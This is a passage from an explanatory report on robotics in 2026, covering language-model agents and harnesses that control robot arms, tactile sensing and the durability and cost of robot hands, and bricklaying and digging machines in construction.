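3. It calls a motion tool and specifies where the fingers should touch and how precisely. The harness plans the whole movement, draws it on the camera image and warns of possible collisions.
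4. If the model accepts the plan, the robot carries it out. The harness compares the gripper's position with the plan after each stage and stops the arm if the error is too large, normally more than 10 millimetres.
5. The model receives the measured error and new pictures, and decides whether to continue, try another grasp or change the plan.

In one simulated kitchen, a head of lettuce kept slipping out of the robot's gripper, so the model had the robot slide it along the counter into the sink.

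This harness raised Astra's success rate on RoboDojo from 22.5% to 57.7% without changing the model. When Wang, Shi and colleagues removed the harness's tools for measuring positions, successes on one set of 50 attempts fell from 46 to 30. In another test, programs written by the model moved the robot without a preview or a report afterwards, and successes fell from 30 out of 30 to 20. Some of those programs finished normally even though the arm had stopped short of its target.

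The trained policies had also improved by November. The table gives success rates for four entries on the RoboDojo leaderboard that month. GO-3 Nano Preview combines an agent with a world action model, a robot-trained model that also predicts what the cameras will see next. WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, a VLA, was the best of the trained policies that worked without an agent.

| Entry | Overall | Generalisation | Precision | Long-horizon | Memory | Open |
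|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra with Auriga | 57.7% | 48.9% | 38.5% | 45.2% | 93.0% | 63.1% |
| GO-3 Nano Preview | 56.4% | 33.7% | 76.0% | 53.5% | 63.7% | 55.3% |
| WALL-OSS-1.0-lite | 35.0% | 37.9% | 29.1% | 32.3% | 56.0% | 19.6% |
| Astra with basic software | 22.5% | 30.5% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 38.7% | 31.0% |

Auriga's success rate also fell less when the simulator randomised the scenes in the generalisation tasks, dropping 7 percentage points compared with 32 for GO-3 Nano Preview.

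### Agents on physical robots

The tests of Auriga all took place in simulation. Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, also tested their harness on 19 tabletop tasks with a real two-armed robot. They ran it with Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. They compared the results with those of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, fine-tuned on ten hours of demonstrations per task, and Dream-1, a world action model that received no extra training. Scores were out of 100, with credit for partial progress.

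| System | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Astra with the harness | 80.5 |
| Qwen with the harness | 53.5 |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 47.75 |
| Dream-1 | 43.5 |

Astra beat π0.5 by a wide margin without any demonstrations. Some of that lead may come from better equipment, because the agents had cameras that measure depth and the other two systems had only ordinary colour images. Astra earned full marks on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, but only 8 out of 20 points on entirely unfamiliar tasks.

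The harness mattered as much here as it did for Auriga. In simulation, Qwen succeeded in 25% of RoboDojo attempts with the harness and 0.8% with the basic software. Yuan and colleagues also tested earlier Qwen models, and none completed a task. Those models often misread pictures and made geometry mistakes, such as reversing the conversion between camera and robot coordinates. Avoiding these mistakes takes general skill in vision and programming, so a better general-purpose model tends to be a better robot controller even if nobody trains it to control robots.

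### Thinking time and contact forces

Most of these successes depend on the robot's situation staying the same while the model produces its reply. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator between replies so that slow responses would not determine the result. They estimated that controlling a legged robot directly would take about 83 commands a second, and that language models could supply one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. That is at least 200 times too slow, and a robot that started to tip over could fall before the next command arrived.

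Auriga's simulation also stops while the model generates a reply. The longest RoboDojo tasks allow 1,900 steps, or 76 seconds of robot movement at 25 steps a second, but an average attempt with Auriga took nearly 19 minutes. Some of that time went to running the simulator. On a real conveyor belt moving at 10 centimetres a second, an object would travel half a metre during a five-second reply.

The delay matters much less when an arm stands on a fixed base and nothing else is moving, because it only makes the task slower. Developers can also have the model plan its next move while the robot carries out the current one, which cut the time for one task from 35 minutes to 12.5 in tests by Yuan and colleagues. But running the models is also expensive. An average RoboDojo attempt with their harness cost $21.29 with Astra and $1.09 with Qwen, which is far too much for a chore such as folding a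 towel.

Contact is a separate problem because the language model in these systems chooses positions, which the robot's own controller turns into motor commands. Auriga's checks will catch a gripper that stops a centimetre short or fingers that close on nothing, but the model doesn't control how hard the fingers press. As the example of the glass showed, a position error of half a millimetre can change the grip force by several newtons. The *Auriga Technical Report* lists force-sensitive manipulation and shorter delays as future work.

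### Training a reasoning model to use robots

Another approach is to improve the model itself. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in simulation, without a harness or demonstrations. At each turn the model looked at the camera images, reasoned in text and wrote how far to move the gripper.

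The training program ran eight attempts at a time from the same starting position. Each attempt earned a reward R of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the program weighted it by

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

It then made the reasoning and movements from attempts with a positive A more likely, and those from attempts with a negative A less likely. If all eight attempts in a group fail, each scores the same as the group average and the model learns nothing. The untrained model succeeded in 1 of 540 RoboDojo attempts, and at that rate only about 1.5% of groups would contain a success. Tang and colleagues therefore started with easier LIBERO tasks, where the model succeeded about 2% of the time and roughly 15% of groups would contain a success.

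Success on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. The team then trained the model further on two simulated RoboDojo tasks, picking up an object and lining up three blocks with a set square, and tested it on the same tasks with a real two-armed robot it had never controlled. It succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, while the untrained model succeeded in none. With only 30 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. This is clear evidence of transfer from simulation to a real robot, but only for two short tasks.

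Across all of RoboDojo, the trained model succeeded in only 21 of 540 attempts, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised. More than two thirds of the attempts ended because the model had used up its context window, the amount of text and images it can take into account at once. The model was also slow, reasoning for about 4.3 seconds before each move on a fast computer. Setting it to reason less cut this to about 1.1 seconds, but its success rate on LIBERO fell to 21.9%.

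A copy of π0.5 trained on LIBERO demonstrations completed 96.9% of the standard tasks. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction asked for something different, its success rate fell to 0.75%, because it tended to carry out the task it had learned in that scene. The reasoning model completed 74.4% of the standard tasks and 57.4% of those with changed instructions.

### Will robots still need specialised models?

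One view is that specialised robot models will become unnecessary. The strongest evidence for it is how quickly language models have improved at controlling robots. GPT-5.5 could do almost none of RoboDojo, and a few months later Astra outranked every trained policy then on the leaderboard. Ilie and colleagues say Claude's progress with the robot dog came from general improvements, without a concerted effort to make it better at robotics. If this continues, a company that already pays for a general-purpose model may have little reason to collect thousands of hours of robot data.

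Results from RoboCasa365, a simulated test in unfamiliar kitchens, also support this view. Astra with Auriga completed 73.2% of attempts. Two other agents, which also used Astra but handed grasping and similar work to a VLA, completed 59.2% and 56.4%. The VLA alone completed 30%. However, the test gives agents a live reading of whether conditions such as "the burner is off" have been met, which a real kitchen would not provide.

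The opposing view is that robots will still need specialised models for fast physical contact. GO-3 Nano Preview, which includes a robot-trained model, succeeded at precision tasks twice as often as Auriga. π0.5 also did better than Astra on the standard LIBERO tasks, where Astra scored 80.6% with its longest reasoning time. A robot-trained model can send 50 commands a second, while a language model takes seconds to send one. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their own results that robots still need trained policies for speed and precision.

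The kitchen and precision results probably differ because the trained models differed in quality. The VLA in the kitchen test completed only 5% of the unfamiliar multi-step tasks by itself, so an agent gained little by relying on it. An agent can gain a great deal from a better one, as GO-3 Nano Preview did on precision tasks. For now, the evidence favours using a general-purpose model to interpret the instruction, plan and notice mistakes, and a trained policy for any contact that the policy handles more reliably. Slow work with rigid, stationary objects may not need the trained policy.

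General-purpose models could also produce the specialised policies themselves, as Gemini 4 Argon did when it practised throwing beanbags in a simulation it had built. Robots would still run on fast, specialised networks, but people would no longer have to train them. Berman and colleagues tested an early form of this by giving language models four hours to train walking and balancing policies. The newer models trained better policies than the older ones, though none got the humanoid off the floor.

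## The robot hand: touch, wear and cost

Trained policies and language models both do worst at precise contact, partly because of the hand they control. Most robots at work today have a two-fingered gripper or a suction cup. Companies also sell hands with five jointed fingers and touch sensors. An advanced one costs more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and lasts between a few weeks and three months in continuous factory work, according to *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？* (杨, 2026), a report in China's National Business Daily.

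### What a hand has to do

Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContactBench 1.0*, observed people doing everyday jobs and sorted most of the contact involved into eight skills:

- picking up thin or small objects
- holding several objects at once
- taking one object out of a pile
- placing an object in a tight spot
- shifting an object within the hand
- pressing a held tool against something
- working doors, drawers and switches
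- fitting parts together

To unlock a door, a person separates one key from the ring, turns it round in the fingers, fits it into the lock and twists. A two-fingered gripper is poor at holding several objects at once, and it can usually shift an object in its grasp only by pushing it against something else.

These jobs also take strength. Xiang and colleagues measured forces of 5 to 10 newtons to press down ordinary door handles, and 5 to 37 newtons to push a charger into ordinary sockets. (One newton is about the weight of 100 grams.) By the friction rule used for the glass of water, with a coefficient of 0.5, two fingers must each squeeze with 37 newtons to push the charger into the tightest socket without slipping. The Allegro Hand, a four-fingered model common in research, produces about 5 newtons, according to a comparison in *DexLink Hand* (2026), which proposes a rival design.

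### Grippers, suction cups and fingers

The parallel-jaw gripper, two flat fingers that open and close, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 versions. Suction cups are common for boxes and parcels, and shippers have moved to soft packaging that the cups can grab more easily. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lived enough for real industrial use. A factory can also arrange for each part to arrive in the same position, so a simple hand is often enough.

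Simple hands can handle only a limited range of objects. Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the warehouse automation company Geek+, told 彭 (2026) in *人形机器人的寿命短板* that two-fingered grippers are durable but cannot handle the millions of different products in a warehouse. He said Geek+ had settled on three fingers, which handle more products and leave room for sturdier motors and cables.

A hand with more fingers needs many small motors in very little space, and engineers have three main ways to fit them in. The table draws on *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) and *ISyHand* (2025).

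| Design | Where the motors sit | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct drive | At the joints or in the palm, one per joint | Simple to build and repair | Heat, weak fingers, bulk, the cost of 16 to 20 motors |
| Linkage | Usually in the palm, moving the fingers through rods | Stiff and precise, little maintenance | Often only 6 independent movements for 11 or 12 joints; collisions can damage gears |
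| Tendon | In the forearm, pulling cables | Slim, fast fingers | Cables stretch, rub and break; bulky forearm |

The Shadow Hand, which OpenAI used for the Rubik's cube, moves its fingers with cables called tendons. Because the cables stretch, a finger's exact position can't be calculated from the motor's position, which makes a tendon hand harder to control and simulate. Several hands launched in 2026 use tendons to close the fingers forcefully and motors or rods in the palm to spread them. Xiaomi designed one with 26 motors after analysing 1,827 factory procedures.

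Makers' figures are a poor guide to which hand is best. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that the Pisa/IIT SoftHand moves 19 joints with a single motor, and its designers did not intend it to shift objects within its grasp. Nine hands in the same survey have a published payload, but no two makers measured it the same way. The Allegro Hand has a finger force of 5 newtons but a payload of up to 5 kilograms, which weighs 49 newtons. It can presumably carry that much only when the load rests on the fingers, as a bag's handle does.

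Touch sensors for a hand can be cheap. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared six that cost between $5 and $965. Some measure how pressure changes the electrical resistance of a thin pad, and one tracks magnets embedded in soft material. The most expensive has a tiny camera that films a soft membrane from the inside as it deforms. A $27 microphone picks up the vibrations of impacts and slips.

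### Brooks's case for touch

In 2025, Figure and Tesla were both trying to teach robots manual skills from video of people. Brooks thinks this cannot work. He starts from three great successes of machine learning, which are speech recognition, image labelling and language models. He argues that engineers had first put the data for all three into a form suited to human perception, although the systems appeared to learn from raw data. Speech systems relied on signal processing from the telephone industry, which had worked out what parts of a sound a listener needs. Image networks group neighbouring pixels, a design based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to record language.

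In all three cases, a person could understand the recorded signal, so it contained the information a machine needed. No such record exists for touch, because nobody has developed a way to capture a touch, store it and replay it to someone else.

Human dexterity depends heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes a video from the laboratory of the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies are collecting the wrong data, and that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

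The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than his. Losing touch in her fingertips made the woman slow and clumsy, but she did light the match, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand and the muscles of her arm.

Teleoperation is also evidence against the strong version of the argument. An operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches, yet Russ Tedrake of MIT says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that present hardware is "incredibly capable" with a human brain in control. If a person can do a task using only the robot's cameras, the images must contain enough information to do it.

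### What cameras and plain grippers can do

Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, designed his Robot Olympics partly to find tasks that robots with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch couldn't do. He expected that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. After Physical Intelligence completed 11 of his 15 tasks within months, he said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" such robots. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of 15.

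Holson's explanation is that a camera on the wrist can see forces indirectly, because rubber fingers bend when they press on something. For a springy finger,

F = kx

where F is the force, k the finger's stiffness and x how far it bends. At a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, a 5-newton grip bends the finger by half a millimetre, which a camera could easily miss. At 1 newton per millimetre it bends by 5 millimetres. A soft finger is also more forgiving, because a position error of half a millimetre changes the grip by 0.5 newtons instead of 5.

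Moving slowly also helps robots handle objects. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares it to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely at low speed without thinking about force. He says this is partly why Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves quickly on its feet but very slowly when it handles car parts. A robot that has to work at human speed cannot rely on slow movement.

The Robot Olympics do not show that cameras are enough for reliable work either. Physical Intelligence succeeded in only about half of its attempts, and Holson warns that a different table or sock might make the robot fail. He also says nobody yet knows how a robot without touch would find keys in a pocket. Carolina Parada leads robotics at Google DeepMind, which builds models that rely on position data. She told Quanta Magazine that her team was surprised by how much robots could do with position data alone, but she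 thinks even an internet-sized amount of it would probably not be enough.

Cost helps explain why training data contains so little touch. A camera costs roughly $12, while wrist sensors that measure force and twist cost thousands of dollars each, according to Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*.

### Policies with and without touch

Since early 2026, several experiments have compared policies trained with and without touch. In one of the most careful, *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), Yang, Tangri and colleagues put two cheap pressure pads on a gripper and ran 1,000 trials. For each task, all the policies learned from the same set of about 200 demonstrations. Every policy had cameras that viewed the scene from further away. The table gives success rates in 60 attempts at three tasks.

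| Task | Distant cameras only | With wrist camera | With touch | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Plug into a socket | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera on all three tasks, although the difference on the plug was small enough to be chance. Touch made no difference in placing a rigid block, where the cameras could see everything. The team used one robot and trained each policy once, so the percentages could change in a repeat.

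Zorin and colleagues tested whether touch could help a robot detect the weight of a can it was lifting. The can looked the same whether it was empty or full of marbles. Policies without touch tended to close the gripper by the same average amount each time, while those with touch learned a different grip for each weight. With a microphone as its touch sensor, the robot plugged in a connector in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 without touch. The $965 sensor did no better overall than the cheap ones.

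A robot that has learned to use touch may do worse when its touch sensor fails than a robot that never had one. In *FELT* (2026), policies with touch succeeded in 35% to 90% of attempts across four tasks, compared with 25% to 65% for policies with cameras only. When the researchers replaced the touch readings with zeros, success fell to between 20% and 55%, which was worse than the camera-only policies on three of the four tasks.

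Adding touch to a large pretrained model can also make it perform worse. Xiang and colleagues gave each policy 30 attempts at tightening a screw with an Allen key. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded 17 times, and a version of it with touch succeeded 3 times. The touch version often stopped too early because the key slipped in the gripper and the policy apparently responded as if the screw were tight. π0.5 plugged in a charger 6 times, and the touch version did so 4 times. The sensors covered only the inside of the fingertips, so they missed collisions elsewhere on the gripper. The policies also failed to learn from the demonstrations how a person feels around for the holes.

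One of the touch policies did have an advantage when the task changed. The researchers trained all the policies on a doorknob that opened after a 60-degree turn, then tested them on identical-looking knobs that needed 72 or 80 degrees. The best touch policy opened these 80% and 53% of the time, while the camera-only policies' success rate fell by half and then almost to zero. But when the knob was 5 millimetres narrower, no policy could grip it.

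In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a better way to combine vision and touch. One network plans a short movement from camera images, and a second corrects the plan four times during the movement using fresh touch readings. They tested the system on two robot hands with 22 joints each, at 12 tasks such as moving an egg and opening a lock, and gave credit for partial progress. It averaged 65%, compared with 35% for the best competing system. Without touch, T-Rex's average on six of the tasks fell from 65% to 42%. Feeding touch data directly into another model, π0.5, reduced that model's average from 17% to 6%.

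The same experiment tested Brooks's claim about video. The researchers had pretrained the model on 22,889 hours of first-person video, which contains no touch, and then on 100 hours of robot data with touch. The average on the six tasks was 18% without either kind of pretraining, 34% with the robot data alone, 45% with the video alone and 65% with both. Video without touch was therefore very useful, contrary to the strong version of Brooks's argument, though he was right that touch adds something cameras miss.

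### How long a hand lasts

Better touch sensing is of little use in a hand that soon breaks. A manager at a Chinese robot company told 彭 that hands from Inspire, a leading supplier, broke after lifting 5-kilogram loads about 50 times. The manager considered 10,000 uses the minimum for industry. Inspire called the breakages an extreme case and said its hands survive up to a million cycles in tests under load.

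Even that would be about one day's work in a warehouse, where Dong says a robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. He says leading hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, or one to two months, and these are the simpler hands with few independent joints. A pair priced at 10,000 yuan would cost about 0.03 yuan per grasp in wear if it lasted 300,000 grasps, and 200 yuan per lift if it failed after 50 lifts.

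Hands wear out in several ways:

- **Gears.** A small motor turns fast but weakly, so a hand often needs gears. A gear ratio of G multiplies the motor's force by G but makes its spinning mass feel G² times heavier at the finger. At a ratio of 100, that is 10,000 times. A finger that hits a table cannot give way quickly, and the gear teeth take the blow.
- **Tendons.** Cables loosen with use. The makers of the ORCA hand say that someone has to tighten them by hand to maintain performance.
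- **Soft parts.** Some fingers bend at a thin flexible strip instead of a hinge. According to *CRAFT* (2026), which presents a hand with rolling joints, such strips break under repeated use. Touch pads wear too, and Xiang and colleagues covered theirs with a protective layer.

Short-lived hands also slow research. Zhang Zhengtao, who chairs a robot-hand maker, told 杨 that a model has to learn from data collected on the hand it will control. Public collections contain only tens of thousands of real recordings of fingered hands doing fine work, compared with about a million for robots in general.

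### Heat and batteries

Overheating limits how hard a hand can grip. A motor's force is proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the grip force produces four times the heat. A finger has little surface area to shed this heat. Holding a heavy box still can heat the motors as much as lifting it, because they need current the whole time.

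Batteries limit how long the whole robot can work. *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026), a short article on a trade site, gives a running time of two to four hours, compared with industrial shifts of eight to twelve. If recharging took as long as running, an employer would need two robots for each post. Swapping batteries avoids most of the waiting but requires spare batteries and a person or machine to change them. A larger battery adds weight that the legs have to carry.

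### What robots and hands cost

Prices for robot hands vary widely, partly because the term covers everything from devices with a few motors to ones with many joints and sensors. Tesla's hand reportedly costs over $6,000 and lasts six weeks (时代财经, *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？*, 2026). Problems with the hand contributed to the delays of Tesla's humanoid.

| Item | Price or cost | Date | Source |
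|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial humanoid, cost to make | $30,000 to $150,000 | October 2026 | Blake |
| Chinese humanoids, typical selling price | Several hundred thousand yuan | July 2026 | 彭 |
| Advanced fingered hand with touch | From over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) to several times that | August 2026 | 杨 |
| Allegro Hand | $17,000 | September 2025 | *ISyHand* |
| Tesla's hand, cost to make | Over $6,000 | June 2026 | 时代财经 |
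| Pair of simple Inspire hands | Under 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) | July 2026 | 彭 |

Competition among Chinese suppliers is pushing hand prices down. *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that developers have not yet shown that these hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost. Humanoid makers are cutting prices too, though many lose money. Their hand suppliers are doing better, according to *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2* (Li, 2026).

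### The cost of an hour's work

The purchase price matters less than what the robot costs for each hour of work. Counting only the robot and its hands, that is

c = (P_r / L_r + P_h / L_h) / s

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and lasts 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of 40-hour weeks. That comes to $6 an hour. A pair of hands that costs $6,000 and lasts 500 hours adds $12, for a total of $18 an hour. If the robot works half as fast as a person, it needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so that work costs $36.

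| Assumptions | Robot, per hour | Hands, per hour | Speed | Cost of one person-hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $6 | $12 | Half | $36 |
| Robot at half the price | $3 | $12 | Half | $30 |
| Hands last 2,000 hours | $6 | $3 | Half | $18 |
| Robot as fast as a person | $6 | $12 | Full | $18 |
| Robot and hands at a quarter of the price | $1.50 | $3 | Half | $9 |

Under these assumptions, making the hands last four times as long saves three times as much as halving the price of the robot. The assumptions may be generous. Six weeks of single shifts is only 240 hours, so a pair of hands that cost $6,000 each and lasted that long would work out at $50 an hour, before adjusting for speed. The formula also leaves out electricity, repairs, failed attempts and the people who step in when a robot gets stuck.

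### Why motors do not get cheaper like chips

Computing became cheap because chip makers kept shrinking transistors, so the same piece of silicon could do more. If that doubles the computing power a dollar buys every two years, a dollar buys 32 times as much after ten years. The parts that perform a calculation can be tiny because they don't have to lift anything. Raising a 5-kilogram box by a metre takes 49 joules however good the robot's software is, and the arm's motors, gears and frame have to be strong enough to deliver it.

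Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be for the loads people lift. On that reasoning, their price might fall to a quarter of its current level, but no further.

Mass production can bring prices down in another way. It spreads the cost of tooling over more units and makes it worth automating the assembly. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly constant share each time total output doubles. If that share is 20%,

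c(n) = c₁ · n^(−0.32)

where c₁ is today's unit cost and n is how many times larger total output has become. Forecasts from the Chinese research firm GGII, cited by 杨, put hand sales in China at 19,200 in 2025 and more than 430,000 in 2030. Total output would then grow roughly fortyfold and the cost of a hand would fall to about 30% of today's. The 20% is an assumption, but the result is close to Brooks's fourfold limit.

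A fall of that size is tiny by the standards of computing, but in the example above, cutting the hand's price to a quarter lowers the cost of a person-hour of work from $36 to $9. Making hands last four times as long would reduce their hourly cost by the same amount. Some makers are already working on durability, and Zhang's company has announced a tendon hand whose cables take three minutes to replace at almost no cost.

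## Construction: bricklaying machines and autonomous diggers

A bricklaying machine avoids most of the trouble with robot hands because it needs only a clamp and picks up the same kind of rigid object thousands of times. Engineers have built machines that lay bricks several times faster than people, but have struggled to sell them. Autonomous excavators do coarser work and have gone further. In August 2026 they began paid digging with nobody in the cab.

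### SAM100 and the difficulty of mortar

In his 2021 essay *Where are the robotic bricklayers*, Brian Potter traces bricklaying machines back to the early 1900s. None of the early ones got far beyond demonstrations. From the late 1980s, researchers tried robot arms with sensors, which could find and place a brick instead of repeating a fixed motion.

Mortar is one reason the early machines failed. Potter's essay describes it as neither quite liquid nor quite solid, and its resistance to flow changes when a mason moves or shakes it. Batches also vary because workers mix it on site. Masons adjust for all this with many small movements that they would probably find hard to explain.

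Construction Robotics, a company in New York State, built SAM100 (Semi-Automated Mason) to lay bricks from a scaffold alongside masons. According to ForConstructionPros, the first version laid 150 bricks an hour and a later one 350, or about 3,000 a day, two to three times the output of a pair of masons. One mason operates the machine and a labourer loads it with bricks and mortar. A second mason fastens the ties that hold the brickwork to the building and removes excess mortar.

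SAM100 also lays only part of a wall, and people lay the rest. On a university arts building in Reno, Nevada, it was due to lay 60,000 of the 100,000 bricks, according to Builder's *Robot Brick Layer Slashes Construction Time*. The machine is best suited to long, straight walls.

Scott Peters, a co-founder of the company, says in ASME's *Safety and Efficiency, Brick by Brick* that SAM100 can lay as many bricks in an hour as a mason lays in a day. The ForConstructionPros figures imply that a mason lays 500 to 750 bricks a day, which would take the machine about one and a half to two hours, and that the machine needs more than eight hours at full speed to lay 3,000.

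The company's simpler product, MULE, lifts heavy blocks while a mason guides them into place. Fortune (2019) reported that the bricklayers' union was more receptive to MULE than to SAM100, which some masons feared would take their jobs.

### How Hadrian X places a block

Hadrian X, a machine with a long boom built by the Australian company FBR, uses adhesive instead of mortar. It works in four steps.

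1. An engineer draws the walls in design software. As Autodesk's *This bricklaying robot is changing the future of construction* explains, FBR's software converts the drawing into a list of blocks, each with its own coordinates.
2. The crew sets up the machine beside the foundation and loads it with blocks.
3. The machine takes a block from its store and applies adhesive.
4. The layhead, a gripping arm at the end of the boom, sets the block down at its coordinates.

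The machine can use the coordinates only if it can locate its layhead. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can calculate this position from its joint angles. A long boom outdoors bends under its load and sways in the wind, so its joint angles don't give the position accurately enough. If a 20-metre boom tilts by a tenth of a degree, its end moves 35 millimetres. FBR uses what it calls dynamic stabilisation, which corrects for movement and vibration in the boom and layhead, according to The Robot Report. The layhead makes these corrections hundreds of times a second.

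The corrections have to be that fast because the boom keeps moving while the machine responds. If the end of the boom sways by A millimetres to either side f times a second, and each correction arrives τ seconds late, the largest remaining error is about

e = 2πfAτ

With a sway of 20 millimetres once a second, a correction that arrives a tenth of a second late leaves an error of about 13 millimetres, while one that arrives five thousandths of a second late leaves an error of 0.6 millimetres.

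Adhesive is easier for a machine to apply than mortar, but the blocks and the foundation have to be more accurate. A mason can thicken a mortar joint by a few millimetres to make up for an uneven brick or a sloping foundation, but a layer of adhesive is too thin for that. FBR designed its own blocks for the machine.

### Fast walls and few sales

In 2015 FBR, then called Fastbrick Robotics, claimed that a prototype could lay 1,000 bricks an hour (Demaitre, 2015, *Robotic bricklayers gear up for construction demand*). FBR's Hadrian X completed its first commercial building, a community centre in Western Australia, in 2020. The work took a week, including a weekend break, and averaged 174 blocks an hour, according to The Market Online. In a February 2024 test with three FBR staff, the machine built a 54-square-metre wall, laying 751 blocks at 330 an hour. In normal use, it needs one operator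 and a second person to drive the vehicle that delivers the blocks, according to Electronics360. It can work in light rain and in winds of up to 60 kilometres an hour.

Blocks are larger than bricks, so wall area is a fairer measure of speed. Ordinary British brickwork takes about 60 bricks per square metre, so 1,000 bricks make about 17 square metres. In October 2025 FBR's newest machine reached about 36 square metres an hour with large blocks, according to FBR's *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026). By this measure, FBR has exceeded the speed it promised.

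FBR's Hadrian bricklaying machine has not found many buyers. FBR demonstrated it on ten houses in Florida, according to FilingReader (2025), and then brought it back to Australia. Australian Manufacturing reported an earlier preliminary agreement for up to 5,000 homes in Mexico. But FBR's revenue in the year to June 2026 was only A$551,558, and its *Appendix 4D Half year report* (2026) shows that A$528,661 of that came from selling trucks. At the end of June, FBR had A$27,814 in cash and accumulated losses of A$204 million. One builder had signed a non-binding agreement to buy a Hadrian for A$7.8 million. By late November, FBR's market value was about A$7 million, less than the price of that one machine, according to InvestSMART's list of FBR announcements.

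FBR has one binding contract to supply walls. Campbell reports in *FBR Boosts Hadrian Homes Scaling Strategy with AMOVEO WaaS Offtake Agreement* that the developer AMOVEO will pay A$400,000 to A$450,000 for 5,400 square metres of wall over two years, including blocks and adhesive. At 36 square metres an hour, laying them would take 150 hours, or about an hour and a half a week.

Laying blocks is also a small part of building a house. Hadrian X has put up the shell of a three-bedroom house in under three days, according to RIBA Journal, but other workers still have to render the walls, run the cables and build the roof. Under its plan for automated housing, FBR aims to finish a home in under 100 days. If the walls take three of those days, laying them instantly would save only about 3% of the time.

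### What makes a site harder than a factory

The contrast between a factory and a building site is "glaring" for anyone trying to automate construction, according to *Robots in Construction* (2024), a report from Leonard, the innovation arm of the French builder VINCI.

A factory can bring each part to the same place, indoors, on a level floor, but the layout of a construction site changes every day. A pallet of tiles or a new wall may block a path that was clear yesterday. Rain softens the ground, and a foundation may be a centimetre lower at one end than the drawing shows. Carpenters, electricians and scaffolders share the space, so a machine with a large moving boom has to wait for them or they have to keep clear of it. The next building usually has a different plan and a different plot.

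This last difference is expensive because someone has to transport the machine, position it, calibrate it and load it before it lays a single block. If that takes S hours, the wall has an area of A square metres and the machine lays r square metres an hour, its average speed over the whole job is

v = A / (S + A/r)

Suppose a house has 200 square metres of wall, the machine lays 36 square metres an hour, and setting up and packing away take eight hours.

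| Case | Set-up | Laying | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One house | 8 hours | 5.6 hours | 15 m² an hour |
| One house, machine twice as fast | 8 hours | 2.8 hours | 19 m² an hour |
| One house, set-up twice as fast | 4 hours | 5.6 hours | 21 m² an hour |
| Five houses from one position | 8 hours | 27.8 hours | 28 m² an hour |

Assuming eight hours of set-up per house, AMOVEO's 5,400 square metres would need 216 hours of set-up for 150 hours of laying. Whenever set-up takes longer than laying, a quicker set-up helps more than a faster machine, and building several houses from one position helps most. A factory robot, by contrast, can spread weeks of installation over years of identical work.

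WLTR, a slower robot from the brickmaker Wienerberger and its partner KM Robotics, has a better commercial record. It is an arm on a mobile base that reaches 3.5 metres high and lays up to 60 square metres a day, less than Hadrian lays in two hours. The companies report 12 robots in use in Europe, more than 100 projects and over 55,000 square metres of wall, according to InternetUA's *У Франції розробили робота-муляра, здатного звести 60 квадратних метрів стіни за день* (2026). That is ten times the area in FBR's contract. At full speed, though, each robot would need only about 76 days to build its share, so these machines also seem to have stood idle most of the time since the first prototype in 2021.

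### Why excavators have gone further

Digging suits a robot much better than bricklaying. If an excavator's bucket or a bulldozer's blade misses by five centimetres, the next pass can remove the ridge it leaves, whereas a brick that far out of place has to come down. An excavator also needs far less set-up than a bricklaying machine for the amount of work it does. Some digging mistakes are still serious, such as hitting a gas pipe or injuring a worker.

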